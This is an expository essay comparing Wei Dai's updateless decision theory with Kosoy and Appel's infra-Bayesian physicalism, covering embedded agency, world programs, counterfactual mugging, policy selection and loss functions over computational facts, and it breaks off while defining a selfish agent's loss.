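# World programs and computational facts: what an agent values in updateless decision theory and in infra-Bayesian physicalism

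## The two theories and the problem they share

Updateless decision theory and infra-Bayesian physicalism are two theories of rational choice for an agent that is a computer program. Wei Dai proposed the first in 2009, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published the second in 2021. A decision theory is a rule that takes what an agent believes and wants and returns what it should do. These two are unusual because the agent's preferences are about computations. In Dai's theory they are about how certain programs run, while in Kosoy and Appel's they are about which programs the physical universe runs and with what results. Both theories grew out of work on artificial intelligence, where the agent really is a program, and both respond to a difficulty that arises when that program is part of the world it acts on.

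### An agent inside its own world

Suppose a program runs on a chip inside a robot and controls the robot. Someone can unplug the chip or copy the program onto a second robot, and a competitor who has read the code can predict what the first robot will do. The usual mathematics of learning agents leaves this out. It treats the agent and the environment as separate, connected only by the actions the agent takes and the observations and rewards it receives. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this separation as the typical assumption of single-agent reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn from reward.

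*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he can treat as a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she acts on, so which action she takes is a fact about that world. Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what she is comparing when she asks which would be best.

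The best-known formal version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal learning agent. AIXI considers every computable environment and gives an environment program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). It discards the programs that its observations contradict and picks the actions with the highest expected reward under the rest. AIXI itself is not computable, unlike the environments it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that if the environment contains a second AIXI agent, the true environment is no longer in the class AIXI considers, and every guarantee that assumed it was there no longer applies.

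Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call AIXI a Cartesian dualist in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They also describe a repair by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, who enlarged AIXI's class of environments with a reflective oracle. This puts agent and environment on the same level of computability. Wyeth and Hutter rate the approach highly, though it still assumes unlimited computing power.

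The repair gives the agent no information about where it is. Physical laws describe fields and particles, while the agent's evidence consists of, say, pixel values from a camera. To predict the pixels, the agent needs the laws plus a translation from particles to pixels. Such translations are called "bridge rules" in this literature. In episode 14 (2022) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Kosoy gives an example of what goes wrong. Someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel turns black. In terms of pixels, "every pixel is black" is a very short description, so the hypothesis "ordinary physics holds until every pixel is black, and then a constant of nature changes" is barely longer than ordinary physics. Under AIXI's weights, a hypothesis whose exception adds ten bits gets about a thousandth of the weight of the plain hypothesis. A physicist would give it practically no weight,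 because singling out the blackening of one particular camera in terms of particles takes an enormously complicated description.

Copies of an agent raise a different problem. If two robots run the same code and have had the same experiences, they will do the same thing. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether one robot should therefore reason as though its decision controls both. A diagram with one agent and one action channel can't express this question.

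The picture also restricts what the agent can value. AIXI's reward is a number that arrives with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, allow a wider class of utility functions, but each still assigns values to histories of interaction between agent and environment. Suppose the agent is meant to care about a person in a distant city but will never hear about that person again. Its history can be the same whether the person is well or ill, so any function of the history gives both cases the same value. At best, the function can reward what the history suggests about the person. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), an exposition and revision of Kosoy and Appel's theory, acknowledges that people have made substantial progress on this problem within the two-channel picture. It also raises the problem that agents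 with different sensors and limbs have preferences over different sets of histories, which makes it hard even to define what it means for two of them to want the same thing.

### Two theories that start from computations

Wei Dai wrote *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) to address a family of puzzles about choice and prediction. In the most famous, Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Taking both boxes therefore yields a thousand dollars more whatever the closed box holds, yet agents who take both mostly find the closed box empty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the web forum LessWrong in February 2009, had a theory for such cases but had not published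 it, and Dai set out to assemble an alternative from the forum's discussions.

Dai asked what follows if the agent's program returns a particular output on a given input. Most immediately, every program that calls the agent's program on that input receives that output. A predictor that simulates the agent is one such caller, and so is the physical universe, which Dai proposed to treat as a program containing the agent's program. The agent then needs only a list of programs it cares about and a utility function over how they run. Dai posted this on 13 August 2009, and the *Timeline of decision theory* notes that the post did not yet use the term "updateless decision theory".

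Kosoy and Appel began with a question about learning: how can a program form and test beliefs about a world that contains it, when nothing separates the agent from the rest of that world? MIRI calls this problem naturalized induction, and Kosoy was a research associate there when she and Appel published their answer in late 2021. Their hypotheses describe the universe from a bird's-eye view, with no privileged viewpoint, and the agent finds itself by searching the hypothetical universe for its own source code. An operation called the bridge transform does this search. If the universe runs that code on a certain input, the agent should expect to observe that input in that universe. Such an agent can also use the theory of evolution to explain why it exists, which Kosoy argues on AXRP makes no sense for an agent that defines everything through its own observations. The same search supplies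 the agent's values, which concern the computations that the universe runs, whether or not the agent observes them.

The new theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, an earlier framework by the same two people for learning with incomplete hypotheses. Kosoy had told AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism solves at least a very large class of the problems for which others had invented updateless decision theory, and that it does so in a fully mathematical form, which the older theory never reached. The two theories therefore overlap by design, at least on the puzzles. Wyeth and Hutter describe both theories as more extreme departures from AIXI than the repairs they review.

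Kosoy has since renamed infra-Bayesian physicalism "Formal Computational Realism". She thinks the new name fits the terminology of academic philosophy better, and that "physicalism" was misleading because a theory of physics is meaningless in this framework without beliefs about mathematics. Later expositions, including *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, still use the older name.

### Programs, policies and beliefs

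A program is a finite text, its source code, that determines which output goes with which input. For example, a program might return "left" on the input "red room" and "right" on the input "green room". Those outputs are mathematical facts, like the roots of a polynomial, and they hold even if no machine ever runs the program. A second program might run the first on "red room" and print the result, "left". If the first program had been different, the second might have printed something else. An agent can also reason about its own source code, because a program can reconstruct its own text using a technique called quining. Dai calls the agent's program S, and Kosoy and Appel call it G.

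A policy specifies what the agent does for each possible observation. If the agent may find itself in a red room or a green one, and can raise its left or right hand, there are four policies: always left, always right, left in red and right in green, and right in red and left in green. Two different programs can have the same policy, for instance if one looks up its answers and the other calculates them.

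The definition of "prime" settles whether 13,872,901,381 is a prime number, and no further fact about the physical world could change the answer, but someone who has not done the arithmetic is still unsure. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what a fully specified computation outputs. Agents like Emmy are logically uncertain about themselves, because an agent's own output is a mathematical fact that it has yet to work out until it finishes deciding. Dai left logical uncertainty to an unspecified subroutine and called it an open problem. A decade later, Demski and Garrabrant still listed combining Dai's theory with logical uncertainty among the field's open problems. Kosoy and Appel instead build beliefs about the outputs of programs into every hypothesis about the world.

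The beliefs in their theory are imprecise. An ordinary Bayesian agent has one probability distribution and averages over it. An agent with an imprecise belief has a set of distributions, treats none as more likely than another, and judges each option by the worst expected result in the set. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a slot machine with two arms. The first arm pays one unit with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile process resets both probabilities before each pull. The worst case is 0.3 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, so the agent pulls the second and has a guaranteed average of 0.4. It keeps pulling that arm even if the first seems to be doing better, since a hostile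 process could be luring it into switching. Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pull the second arm. But the Bayesian had to pick a prior, and with some other priors within the same limits it would have pulled the first.

Beliefs of this kind are useful to an agent inside its world because the agent is smaller than the world and cannot hold a complete model of it. It needs to be definite about some things while leaving others open. Kosoy discusses an agent that receives one bit a day and has a correct rule for the even days among its hypotheses, but nothing that fits the odd days. A Bayesian must assume something about the odd days, perhaps that the bits are fair coin tosses. If the odd bits are ones only a third of the time, this wrong assumption can prevent the agent from settling on the correct rule even for the even days.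 A set of distributions can specify the even bits and leave the odd bits open.

This caution can lower an agent's score when danger is rare, as Aryal and colleagues found in another experiment. In some worlds, the better arm of a machine carried a small chance of losing 1,000 points. When 99 per cent of worlds were dangerous but a Bayesian agent's prior probability of danger was 1 per cent, the Bayesian had a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent, against 4 per cent for the worst-case agent. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe and the Bayesian's prior was right, the worst-case agent's median shortfall from the best possible policy was 39.6 points, and the Bayesian's was 0.4.

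The word "updateless" describes how an agent treats evidence. Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, from March 2009, illustrates this. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. If the agent starts with $100, a policy of paying leaves it with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way. Suppose the coin lands heads. An agent that updates on this drops the tails case from its calculation, compares $0 with $100, and refuses. An agent that evaluates its options by the beliefs it had before the toss pays and ends up $100 poorer. *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a forum post from 2010, says that learning which way the coin fell "doesn't affect anything". Kosoy describes her own formalism as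 updateless too, because the agent chooses a policy in advance, and what looks like learning is the part of that policy that applies after certain observations.

Dai's agent maximises expected utility, whereas Kosoy and Appel's minimises worst-case expected loss over its set of beliefs. Using loss instead of utility only changes the sign. If failing to get paid counts as a loss of one, the expected loss is at most 0.7 for the first arm of the slot machine and at most 0.6 for the second, so the agent still pulls the second arm.

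The difference in what the two agents care about is harder to remove by translating one theory into the other. Dai's agent cares how given programs turn out, while Kosoy and Appel's agent cares which programs the universe runs. For example, Dai's agent may have on its list a program that simulates a person sitting in a red room. It then has preferences about how that person fares, even if no machine ever runs the simulation. For Kosoy and Appel's agent, the loss can depend on whether something in the physical universe, such as a computer or a brain, runs the simulation.

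## World programs: how updateless decision theory states what an agent values

In Wei Dai's theory, a list of programs P1, P2, …, usually called world programs, and a utility function U together determine everything an agent values. Dai calls the full record of a program's run its execution history, and writes E1 for a history of P1, E2 for a history of P2, and so on. U takes a vector of histories, ⟨E1, E2, …⟩, and returns a number. The agent's observations and actions affect that number only if they change how some program on the list runs.

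### The algorithm of 2009

The agent's own program is S. It receives an input X, a string of bits that holds all its memories and sense data, and must return an output string Y. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, S takes each possible Y in turn and works out how the programs on its list would run if it returned that Y on input X. It relies here on a subroutine that Dai calls its "mathematical intuition", which supplies a probability distribution P_Y over vectors of execution histories. S then multiplies the probability of each vector by its utility and adds up the products:

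Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) · U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩)

S returns the Y with the largest sum. U is the same for every Y, so Y affects the sum only through the probabilities P_Y. Dai leaves the subroutine to determine what P_Y should be for an output that S will not return.

A small example has two world programs. P1 calls S on the input "red room" and prints 3 if S returns "left" and 1 if it returns "right". P2 instead calls another program, S′, on the same input, and prints 0 for "left" and 5 for "right". U is the sum of the two printed numbers. The agent's mathematical intuition gives a probability of 0.9 that S′ returns whatever S returns. If S returns "left", the two programs print 3 and 0 with probability 0.9, and 3 and 5 with probability 0.1, so the expected utility is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 8 = 3.5. For "right" it is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.5, so S returns "right". An agent that considered only P1, the program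 that calls it, would choose "left".

Dai calls the effect on P1 a computational consequence of the choice and the effect on P2 a logical consequence. Logical consequences can be partial. For example, S′ might return only the first bit of S's output, or match S's output on only some inputs.

In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), McAllister restated the algorithm with every set and function defined explicitly. Each world program comes with a set of histories that it might produce, as far as the algorithm or its writers know. Nearly all of these histories are impossible, because a program without random inputs has only one run, but S can't rule them out until it has done the mathematics. The intuition becomes a function M(X, Y, E), the probability that the programs run as the vector E describes if S returns Y on input X. For each X and Y, these probabilities must sum to 1. McAllister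 believes Dai generally assumes the intuition has access to the world programs' source code, but the formalism works with any source of probabilities. Dai described expected utility as a placeholder until someone finds the right way to decide under mathematical uncertainty.

### Weights on programs, and what they mean

One reason for having a list is that the agent may not know which program its universe corresponds to. It then needs preferences about every candidate. If what it wants in one program never depends on what happens in another, U splits into a sum:

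U(⟨E1, E2, …⟩) = w1·u1(E1) + w2·u2(E2) + …

Here each program has a weight w and its own utility function u. If the weights add up to 1, they have the same form as a probability distribution over candidate universes, and the agent does the same calculation as an ordinary agent that is unsure which world it lives in.

Some preferences can't be expressed as a weighted sum over programs. Suppose an agent wants a certain poem to survive in at least one of two programs, P1 and P2, and sees no value in a second surviving copy. It can save the poem in P1 alone, save it in P2 alone, or take a gamble that saves it in both if some distant digit of π is even and in neither if the digit is odd. The agent hasn't computed the digit and gives each case a probability of one half. Saving the poem for certain in either program has an expected utility of 1, and the gamble has 0.5. If U were a weighted sum,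 the two safe options would be worth w1 and w2, and the gamble would be worth their average, which can't be lower than both. A weighted sum therefore can't represent this agent's preferences, but a utility function over whole vectors can.

Even when U splits, the agent's choices depend only on the product of each weight and its utility. Doubling w1 and halving u1 doesn't change what the agent does, so its behaviour alone can't show whether a large w1 means that it thinks P1 is likely or that it cares a lot about it. Dai discussed this ambiguity in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (December 2009). If only one possible world is real, a world's weight might be the agent's degree of belief that it is the real one. If all of them are real, the weight might be the agent's degree of belief that it is in that world. The weight might also measure how real the world is, or how much the agent cares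 about it.

Dai objected that the alternatives to caring make the weights arbitrary where they shouldn't be. Before observing anything, an agent has no information about the process that selects the real world or assigns degrees of reality. Equal weights don't solve this, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1. Dai leaned towards caring because people are allowed to have arbitrary values, though he admitted that this might just add another hard problem to those already called "values".

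The usual way to try to choose weights neutrally is to give shorter programs more weight, as AIXI does. Dai objected that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, so the weights depend on which language somebody picked. David Matolcsi, in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), makes the same objection with a language in which "the laws of physics, plus Bigfoot in the next room" is a very short program. Changing the language alters the weights by at most a constant factor, and the predictions converge with unlimited evidence, but agents have to make decisions with limited evidence. Matolcsi also repeats Dai's puzzle about trustworthy aliens who report that they own a halting oracle, a device that can tell whether any given program ever stops. If the list of universes includes only computable ones, their report gets no weight. The choice of weights was therefore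 still open after seventeen years. The theory can be used without settling it, and a participant in the discussion of *Another attempt to explain UDT* pointed out that Dai's worked problems use small, specialised sets of weights.

If weights express concern, it seems that an agent could care only about the worlds in which everything goes well for it. A commenter under *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* raised this as the "wishful thinking" prior. The reply was that people don't do this because they in fact care about the other worlds too. If you had a watertight argument that all possible worlds are real and still wouldn't put all your money into lottery tickets, you probably already care more about simple worlds. That seems right as a description of most people, but it gives no reason to criticise someone who cares only about the lucky worlds. Dai's reading implies that such a person has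 strange values but no false beliefs.

### Counterfactual mugging as a program

Nesov's post *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) introduced the coin-toss problem, called the predictor Omega, and ruled out the easy reasons for paying. The agent first hears of the game after the toss, so it couldn't have committed to paying beforehand, and it will never meet Omega again. Unlike a quantum coin, the coin lands the same way in practically all branches of reality, so the agent can't pay on the grounds that another version of it is collecting the money.

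Dai wrote the problem as a short program that takes the coin's side as its argument and starts with a balance of $100. (Dai's Omega asks for money on heads, while Nesov's asks on tails.) On heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". On tails, it runs Omega's prediction routine on S and the input "heads", and adds $10,000 if the routine predicts "give $100". The agent's utility is the average of the two runs' final balances, so in effect there are two world programs with equal weights.

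With a reliable predictor, paying yields $5,050 on average and refusing yields $100. The difference of $4,950 is the expected gain that Nesov calculated from agreeing to pay. For an unreliable predictor, let q be the probability that it predicts payment if S pays, and r the probability that it predicts payment if S refuses. Paying is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000q), or 50 + 5,000q, and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000r. Dai required only that paying make a prediction of payment more likely by a large enough margin. With these stakes, paying is better whenever q exceeds r by more than 0.01, or one percentage point.

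S does this calculation after receiving the input "heads", but it still counts the tails run at half weight. The algorithm never removes programs that the input seems to rule out. If a program runs the same way whatever S returns on "heads", it adds the same amount to the sum for every output, so it doesn't affect which output is best. The tails run does affect this, because Omega's routine depends on what S returns on "heads". Dai credited this solution to Nesov.

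When nothing in one run depends on choices made in another, the same procedure gives the same answers as Bayesian updating. Dai's second example is an urn with five red and five white balls. A program draws them one at a time, and before each draw it calls S on the colours so far to get a probability that the next ball is red. S's score for each draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. Its best first answer is 0.5. If the first ball is red, its best next answer is 4/9, since S receives the history "red" only in runs that began with a red ball, and in those runs four of the nine remaining balls are red. The other runs call S on a different history, so this answer can't affect them. An agent that answers like this throughout scores about −7.98 in total, whatever the order of the balls, while one that always answers 0.5 scores −10.

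The two methods give different answers when the number of copies of an agent varies. In response to Dai's post, Yudkowsky imagined a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, the agent is put in a red room. If it lands heads, one copy of the agent is put in a red room and a googolplex of copies (1 followed by 10^100 zeros) are put in green rooms. A copy in a red room might conclude that the coin almost certainly landed tails, since on heads it would have expected to be in a green room. In Dai's theory, the heads run and the tails run each call S on "red room" once, so with equal weights the agent in the red room bets on the coin at even odds. Yudkowsky called this "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards", but he also thought the argument for Dai's approach might force people to accept it.

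The form of U explains some of the resistance to these verdicts. Most people who refuse to pay Omega want to say that they are in the heads world and that money in the other one is of no use to them. U can give any weight to the heads run, but it can't give more weight to whichever run the agent finds itself in, because it would then have to change with the input X, which is not among its arguments. Two copies of an agent therefore always rank outcomes in the same way, even when each would rather be the one who gets the money. Someone who thinks it reasonable to care specially about oneself, rather than about a person who fits a certain description, can fairly object that Dai's formalism excludes this value before any calculation starts.

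### Choosing a whole policy

In February 2010 Dai found a simple problem that his algorithm gets wrong. Omega copies the agent and tells one copy it is number 1 and the other it is number 2. Each must pick A or B without talking to the other. If they pick different letters, each gets $10. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

The copy that receives "1" has to work out what its choice implies about S's output on "2". If picking A implies that the other copy picks A, then by symmetry picking B implies that the other picks B, and both choices earn nothing. If instead picking A implies that the other picks B, and picking B implies that the other picks A, then both choices look equally good, and the agent picks one of them, say A. The other copy runs the same code and faces the same tie, so it also picks A, and neither gets any money. The old rule would work with an intuition that was certain from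 the start that copy 1 picks A and copy 2 picks B, but then the intuition would have solved the problem before the rule was applied.

Dai's repair, which he named UDT1.1, makes the agent choose a policy instead of a single output. S puts its input aside and considers every mapping f from possible inputs to outputs. In McAllister's notation, the expected utility of a policy is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

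The sum runs over all vectors E of execution histories, and M(f, E) is now the probability that the world programs run as E describes if S implements the policy f. S finds the best policy, f*, before it looks at its input X, and then returns f*(X). The copying problem has four policies, and in two of them the copies choose different letters. Since both copies run the same code, they break the tie between these two policies in the same way. If they choose "A for 1, B for 2", the copy that sees 1 returns A, the copy that sees 2 returns B, and each gets $10.

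Dai had come close to this idea in the discussion of the original post, where he described a giant lookup table that the agent's creator would write if given unlimited time. The table would list the best output for every possible input, and Dai suggested that S should return its entry for X. Finding f* takes no input, so, as McAllister observes, S can do the calculation once and remember the result. The calculation would be very long, because an agent with thirty possible inputs and two possible outputs already has more than a billion policies to compare. Dai had described the original algorithm as a brute-force search only for simplicity, and expected that a real agent would need a cleverer way to find its best output.

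The repair changes nothing in counterfactual mugging, because only the output on "heads" matters there. It works for the copies because they share their code and preferences. Agents with different code and goals have no common f* to look up. Dai saw the copying problem as a bad sign for them, because if reasoning about correlations between outputs could fail with an agent and its copy, it probably would not be enough to bring different agents to a fair outcome.

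### The universe as one more program

Dai extends these short world programs to physics by treating the whole universe as another program on the list, one that runs S as a subroutine, or more generally as a mathematical object with S embedded in it. An agent that receives a camera image X searches its candidate universes for the places where they call S on X, and chooses the output that makes the histories of those universes best according to U. U can depend on any part of a universe's history, including parts the agent will never observe, so the agent can care about the person in a distant city from whom it will never hear again. A reward that arrives with the agent's observations could not capture this concern.

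For this to work, somebody has to translate preferences about the world into preferences about a program. The history of a physics program might be an enormous table of field values, with no entry for people or health. The utility function has to identify the person in the distant city from that table and determine whether they are well. It has to do this for every candidate physics on the list, including some in which matter consists of things nobody has thought of. Dai said only that if the translation is faithful, the agent's decision should also be the best one by the original preferences. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, he calls faithful translation "a second major open problem", alongside mathematical uncertainty, but offers no method for doing it.

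A similar gap concerns the agent's place in the universe. In a program that computes the laws of physics, the agent appears as a region where the field values describe a chip, and what the chip does next depends on what S returns. The program contains no explicit call to S. Dai's notion of logical consequences covers this dependence, but the agent has to recognize it using its mathematical intuition.

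Dai then proposed a much larger domain, the physicist Max Tegmark's Level IV multiverse, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. An agent for such a multiverse needs preferences over all mathematical structures, which Dai suggested writing as a utility function over combinations of sentences in formal set theory. The agent would then "optimize" all of mathematics, which in practice means the parts that depend logically on its own output and that it can reason about or at least have intuitions about. It can't make 7 even, but what S returns is itself a mathematical fact from which others follow.

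Dai thought this should be the default setting for a general decision theory, because we can't rule out that Tegmark is right. Nor can we rule out that we have preferences directly about mathematical structures, in which case it wouldn't matter whether they exist physically. Dai's theory also came from thinking about the multiverse. In the discussion of the post, he asked what the consequences of a choice could be except logical consequences if all mathematical structures exist. One commenter thought he was making the problem needlessly hard by bringing in the multiverse before the theory worked on simple finite worlds. Dai replied that he included the sketch to show how much work was left. Both open problems become harder in this setting, since the agent needs intuitions about every area of mathematics and its designers need to translate vague human wishes into preferences over all of it.

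The formalism does not itself represent whether anything runs a program. Let P1 be a physical universe, and let P2 simulate a person in a red room who gets dinner if S returns "left" and goes hungry if it returns "right". The history of P2 is a mathematical fact. The dinner contributes to U in the same way whether P1 contains a thousand computers running P2 or none, unless U is defined to depend on the presence of such computers in the history of P1.

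If designers want an agent to care only about simulated people whom some machine actually simulates, they could take P2 off the list and have U reward the histories of P1 in which a computer runs the simulation and the person eats. But they would have to specify which patterns of voltages, or of falling dominoes, amount to running P2, and Dai's theory has no definition of this. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, makes such a definition central to its theory. Its bridge transform determines, roughly, which computations the physical universe executes.

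## Computational facts: how infra-Bayesian physicalism states what an agent values

In Kosoy and Appel's theory, an agent's loss depends on what programs output and on what the physical universe determines about those outputs. A universe determines a program's output if a computer in it runs the program, and leaves the output open if nothing in it depends on the answer.

### Computational universes and manifest facts

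Infra-Bayesian physicalism starts with a finite set of programs R, each of which returns one symbol from a finite alphabet Σ. (Kosoy and Appel spread longer outputs over several programs.) A computational universe, written y, assigns an output to every program in R. The set of all these assignments is Γ = Σ^R. Most members of Γ contain mathematical errors. In some, for example, a correct primality test returns "yes" for 9. An agent that hasn't done the mathematics can't tell which members contain errors. Some programs never halt, so they have no output. Kosoy explains on AXRP that y can assign them one anyway, because the agent will never see evidence about it.

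In the earlier example of the red and green rooms, let the first program be the agent's code G run on the input "red room" and the second be G run on "green room". Let 0 mean raising the left hand and 1 mean raising the right. Then Γ = {00, 01, 10, 11}, and these four computational universes are the agent's four policies. For example, 01 is the policy of raising the left hand in the red room and the right hand in the green room.

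The manifest facts are a subset α of Γ, containing the computational universes that physics does not rule out. Suppose a robot running G stands in a red room and raises its left hand, and nothing anywhere depends on what G would do in a green room. Then α = {00, 01}. The first program is realized because its output is the same in every member of α, and the second is not. The bridge transform, defined in the next section, derives beliefs about α from beliefs about physics.

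Physics can't settle something false, so the correct y always belongs to α. The set of pairs that meet this condition is

elΓ = {(y, α) : α ⊆ Γ and y ∈ α}

In the example, α can be any of 15 non-empty sets. Pairing each set with each of its members gives 32 pairs.

| α | What physics settles | Programs realized | Pairs (y, α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {00}, {01}, {10}, {11} | Both outputs | Both | 4 |
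| {00, 01}, {10, 11} | The output in the red room | First only | 4 |
| {00, 10}, {01, 11} | The output in the green room | Second only | 4 |
| {00, 11} | The outputs are equal | Neither | 2 |
| {01, 10} | The outputs differ | Neither | 2 |
| {00, 01, 10}, {00, 01, 11}, {00, 10, 11}, {01, 10, 11} | One combination is ruled out | Neither | 12 |
| {00, 01, 10, 11} | Nothing | Neither | 4 |

The set {00, 11} is an example of entanglement without realization. A competitor might read G's source code, notice that it never uses the colour of the room, and write this down without working out which hand G raises. The universe then contains a record that the two outputs are equal, but not of what they are. Realization can also be partial. If a program returns a digit and α leaves open only the even digits, physics determines that the output is even but not which even digit it is.

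A list of the realized programs and their outputs could describe only nine of the 15 sets. Kosoy and Appel use subsets of Γ instead of such lists so that they can also describe the other six, which are the set in which the outputs are equal, the set in which they differ, and the four sets with three members.

### A loss with two arguments

The loss function L: elΓ → ℝ assigns a number to each pair (y, α). Once a program is realized, α fixes its output, so y adds information only about outputs that α leaves open. The pairs (00, {00, 11}) and (11, {00, 11}) have the same manifest facts but different mathematical facts. L can give them different values. For example, an agent that never enters either room might still dislike being the kind of agent that would raise its left hand.

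In the example of the simulated person who gets dinner or goes hungry, a single program can run the simulation and return 1 for dinner and 0 for hunger. The four possible pairs are then (0, {0}), (1, {1}), (0, {0, 1}) and (1, {0, 1}). In the last two, nothing runs the simulation. An agent that wants something to run the simulation and the person to eat in it could have a loss of 0 for (1, {1}) and 1 for the other three pairs. An agent that cares only about the mathematics would have a loss of 0 whenever y = 1, whether or not anything runs the program. This loss ignores α and is the closest counterpart to a Dai-style utility function over how a program runs. An agent that would rather have no simulation than one in which the person goes hungry needs a higher loss for (0, {0}) than for (0, {0, 1}), which the monotonicity principle of the 2021 theory forbids.

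### The argument for valuing computations

It would be more natural to define the loss over physical states, since most people who want paperclips want physical ones. Kosoy and Appel reject this in three steps:

1. Each hypothesis has its own set of physical states, Φ, so a loss defined on the states of one hypothesis is undefined on those of another.
2. Requiring every hypothesis to include a mapping from its Φ to a fixed "value ontology" Φ₀, such as arrangements of paperclips, restores bridge rules and their faults.
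3. Programs are the same whatever the universe is made of, so the loss should concern the computations that physics realizes.

The problem in step 1 is called an ontological crisis. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc describes an agent that uses classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum theory in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer has a clear meaning. An agent that valued only its own observations would avoid the problem, but de Blanc objects that a reward signal is a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. This objection seems right, and step 1 holds for any agent that values things outside itself and compares different theories of physics.

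*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses a different kind of Φ, in which each physical state is a list of outcomes for all possible measurements on the agent and its environment together. The programs are still the agent's code on each possible history, so Γ is still the set of policies, and Kosoy and Appel's loss for a selfish agent applies unchanged. A policy's expected loss can differ from its expected loss under the Copenhagen interpretation, in which the system collapses at each observation. The paper proves only a weaker long-run relationship between the two, for environments where the agent can always get from any state to any other.

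Step 2 relies on two faults of bridge rules. The first is the problem of the towel over the camera. If a hypothesis already contains a mapping from particles to paperclips, then adding "when all the paperclips are red, a constant of nature doubles" makes it only slightly longer, so the agent takes this absurd exception too seriously. The second is that an adversary in a different universe could arrange the particles there so that a very short mapping translates them into the things the agent values. The short mapping gives extra weight to the hypothesis that the agent lives in that universe, so the adversary can influence what the agent does.

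Both faults arise because each hypothesis comes with its own mapping. De Blanc had already proposed calculating the mapping from the structure of the two models. Each model has a finite set of hidden states, probabilities of moving between them after each action, and probabilities of producing each observation. The mapping φ takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over the states of the old one, and a second mapping goes the other way. De Blanc's method searches for the pair of mappings that lets each model best reproduce the other's state transitions and observations. The new utility function is the old one applied to the result of φ.

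De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten searches, φ matched the ends of the new corridor with the ends of the old one, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner positions. The right end kept a utility of 1 and everything else got 0, as one would hope.

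A goal at the end of a corridor is an easy case. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position, the same φ would have given the new second position a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5, though nobody had decided that the middle was half as good. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. The method also assumes that both models have the same actions and observations, so it relies on the boundary between agent and environment that Kosoy and Appel want to remove.

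Still, de Blanc's method shows that not every mapping is a harmful bridge rule. A hypothesis doesn't have to contain the mapping, so mentioning red paperclips would add substantially to its complexity. But an adversary might design a universe whose structure the search would match to the wrong things. Kosoy and Appel's solution also applies one fixed rule, the bridge transform, to every hypothesis, with elΓ in the role of the value ontology. Their argument therefore shows that hypotheses should not choose their own translations, but not that the shared translation has to go through computations.

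### What follows if only computations matter

The case for step 3 depends partly on whether its consequences are acceptable. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the underlying view as computationalist metaphysics, on which something exists if and only if the universe instantiates a certain computation, anywhere and in any way. One consequence is that a simulation of a thing is as good as the thing itself.

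Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, tested this with an agent that wants chairs if the universe is classical and sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy replied that, in some sense, an agent can't have this preference. Filan then compared a quantum universe containing a computer simulation of a classical universe to a classical universe containing a computer simulation of a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that the loss function can't really distinguish them, because it depends on which computations run and not on what runs them. She said one can find this objectionable, or liberating because it removes the need to ask whether we live in a simulation.

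The number of copies doesn't matter either. If two servers run the same program on the same input, α is the same as if only one did. Kosoy argues that the number isn't well defined anyway. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, and perhaps they still do in the same room. But it is unclear whether a computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors counts as two, or whether thicker wires make more copies.

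These cases show that borderline copies are hard to count, but they don't establish the theory's implication that a hundred people having a good day matter no more than one if their computations are exactly the same. The objection is weaker for real people, because their experiences differ and so they count as different computations. An agent can also still care about numbers inside a computation, for instance by preferring a simulated world with a thousand paperclips to one with ten.

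### Constructing the loss function

For a selfish agent, begin with an ordinary loss ℓ(d) for every complete life d, meaning a full sequence of actions and observations up to a fixed time limit. The relevant program is the agent's own code, G. A history is realized if α settles what G does at every stage of it and those are the actions in the history. If X is the set of realized histories, then

L(y, α) = min over h in X of ( max over d extending h of ℓ(d) )

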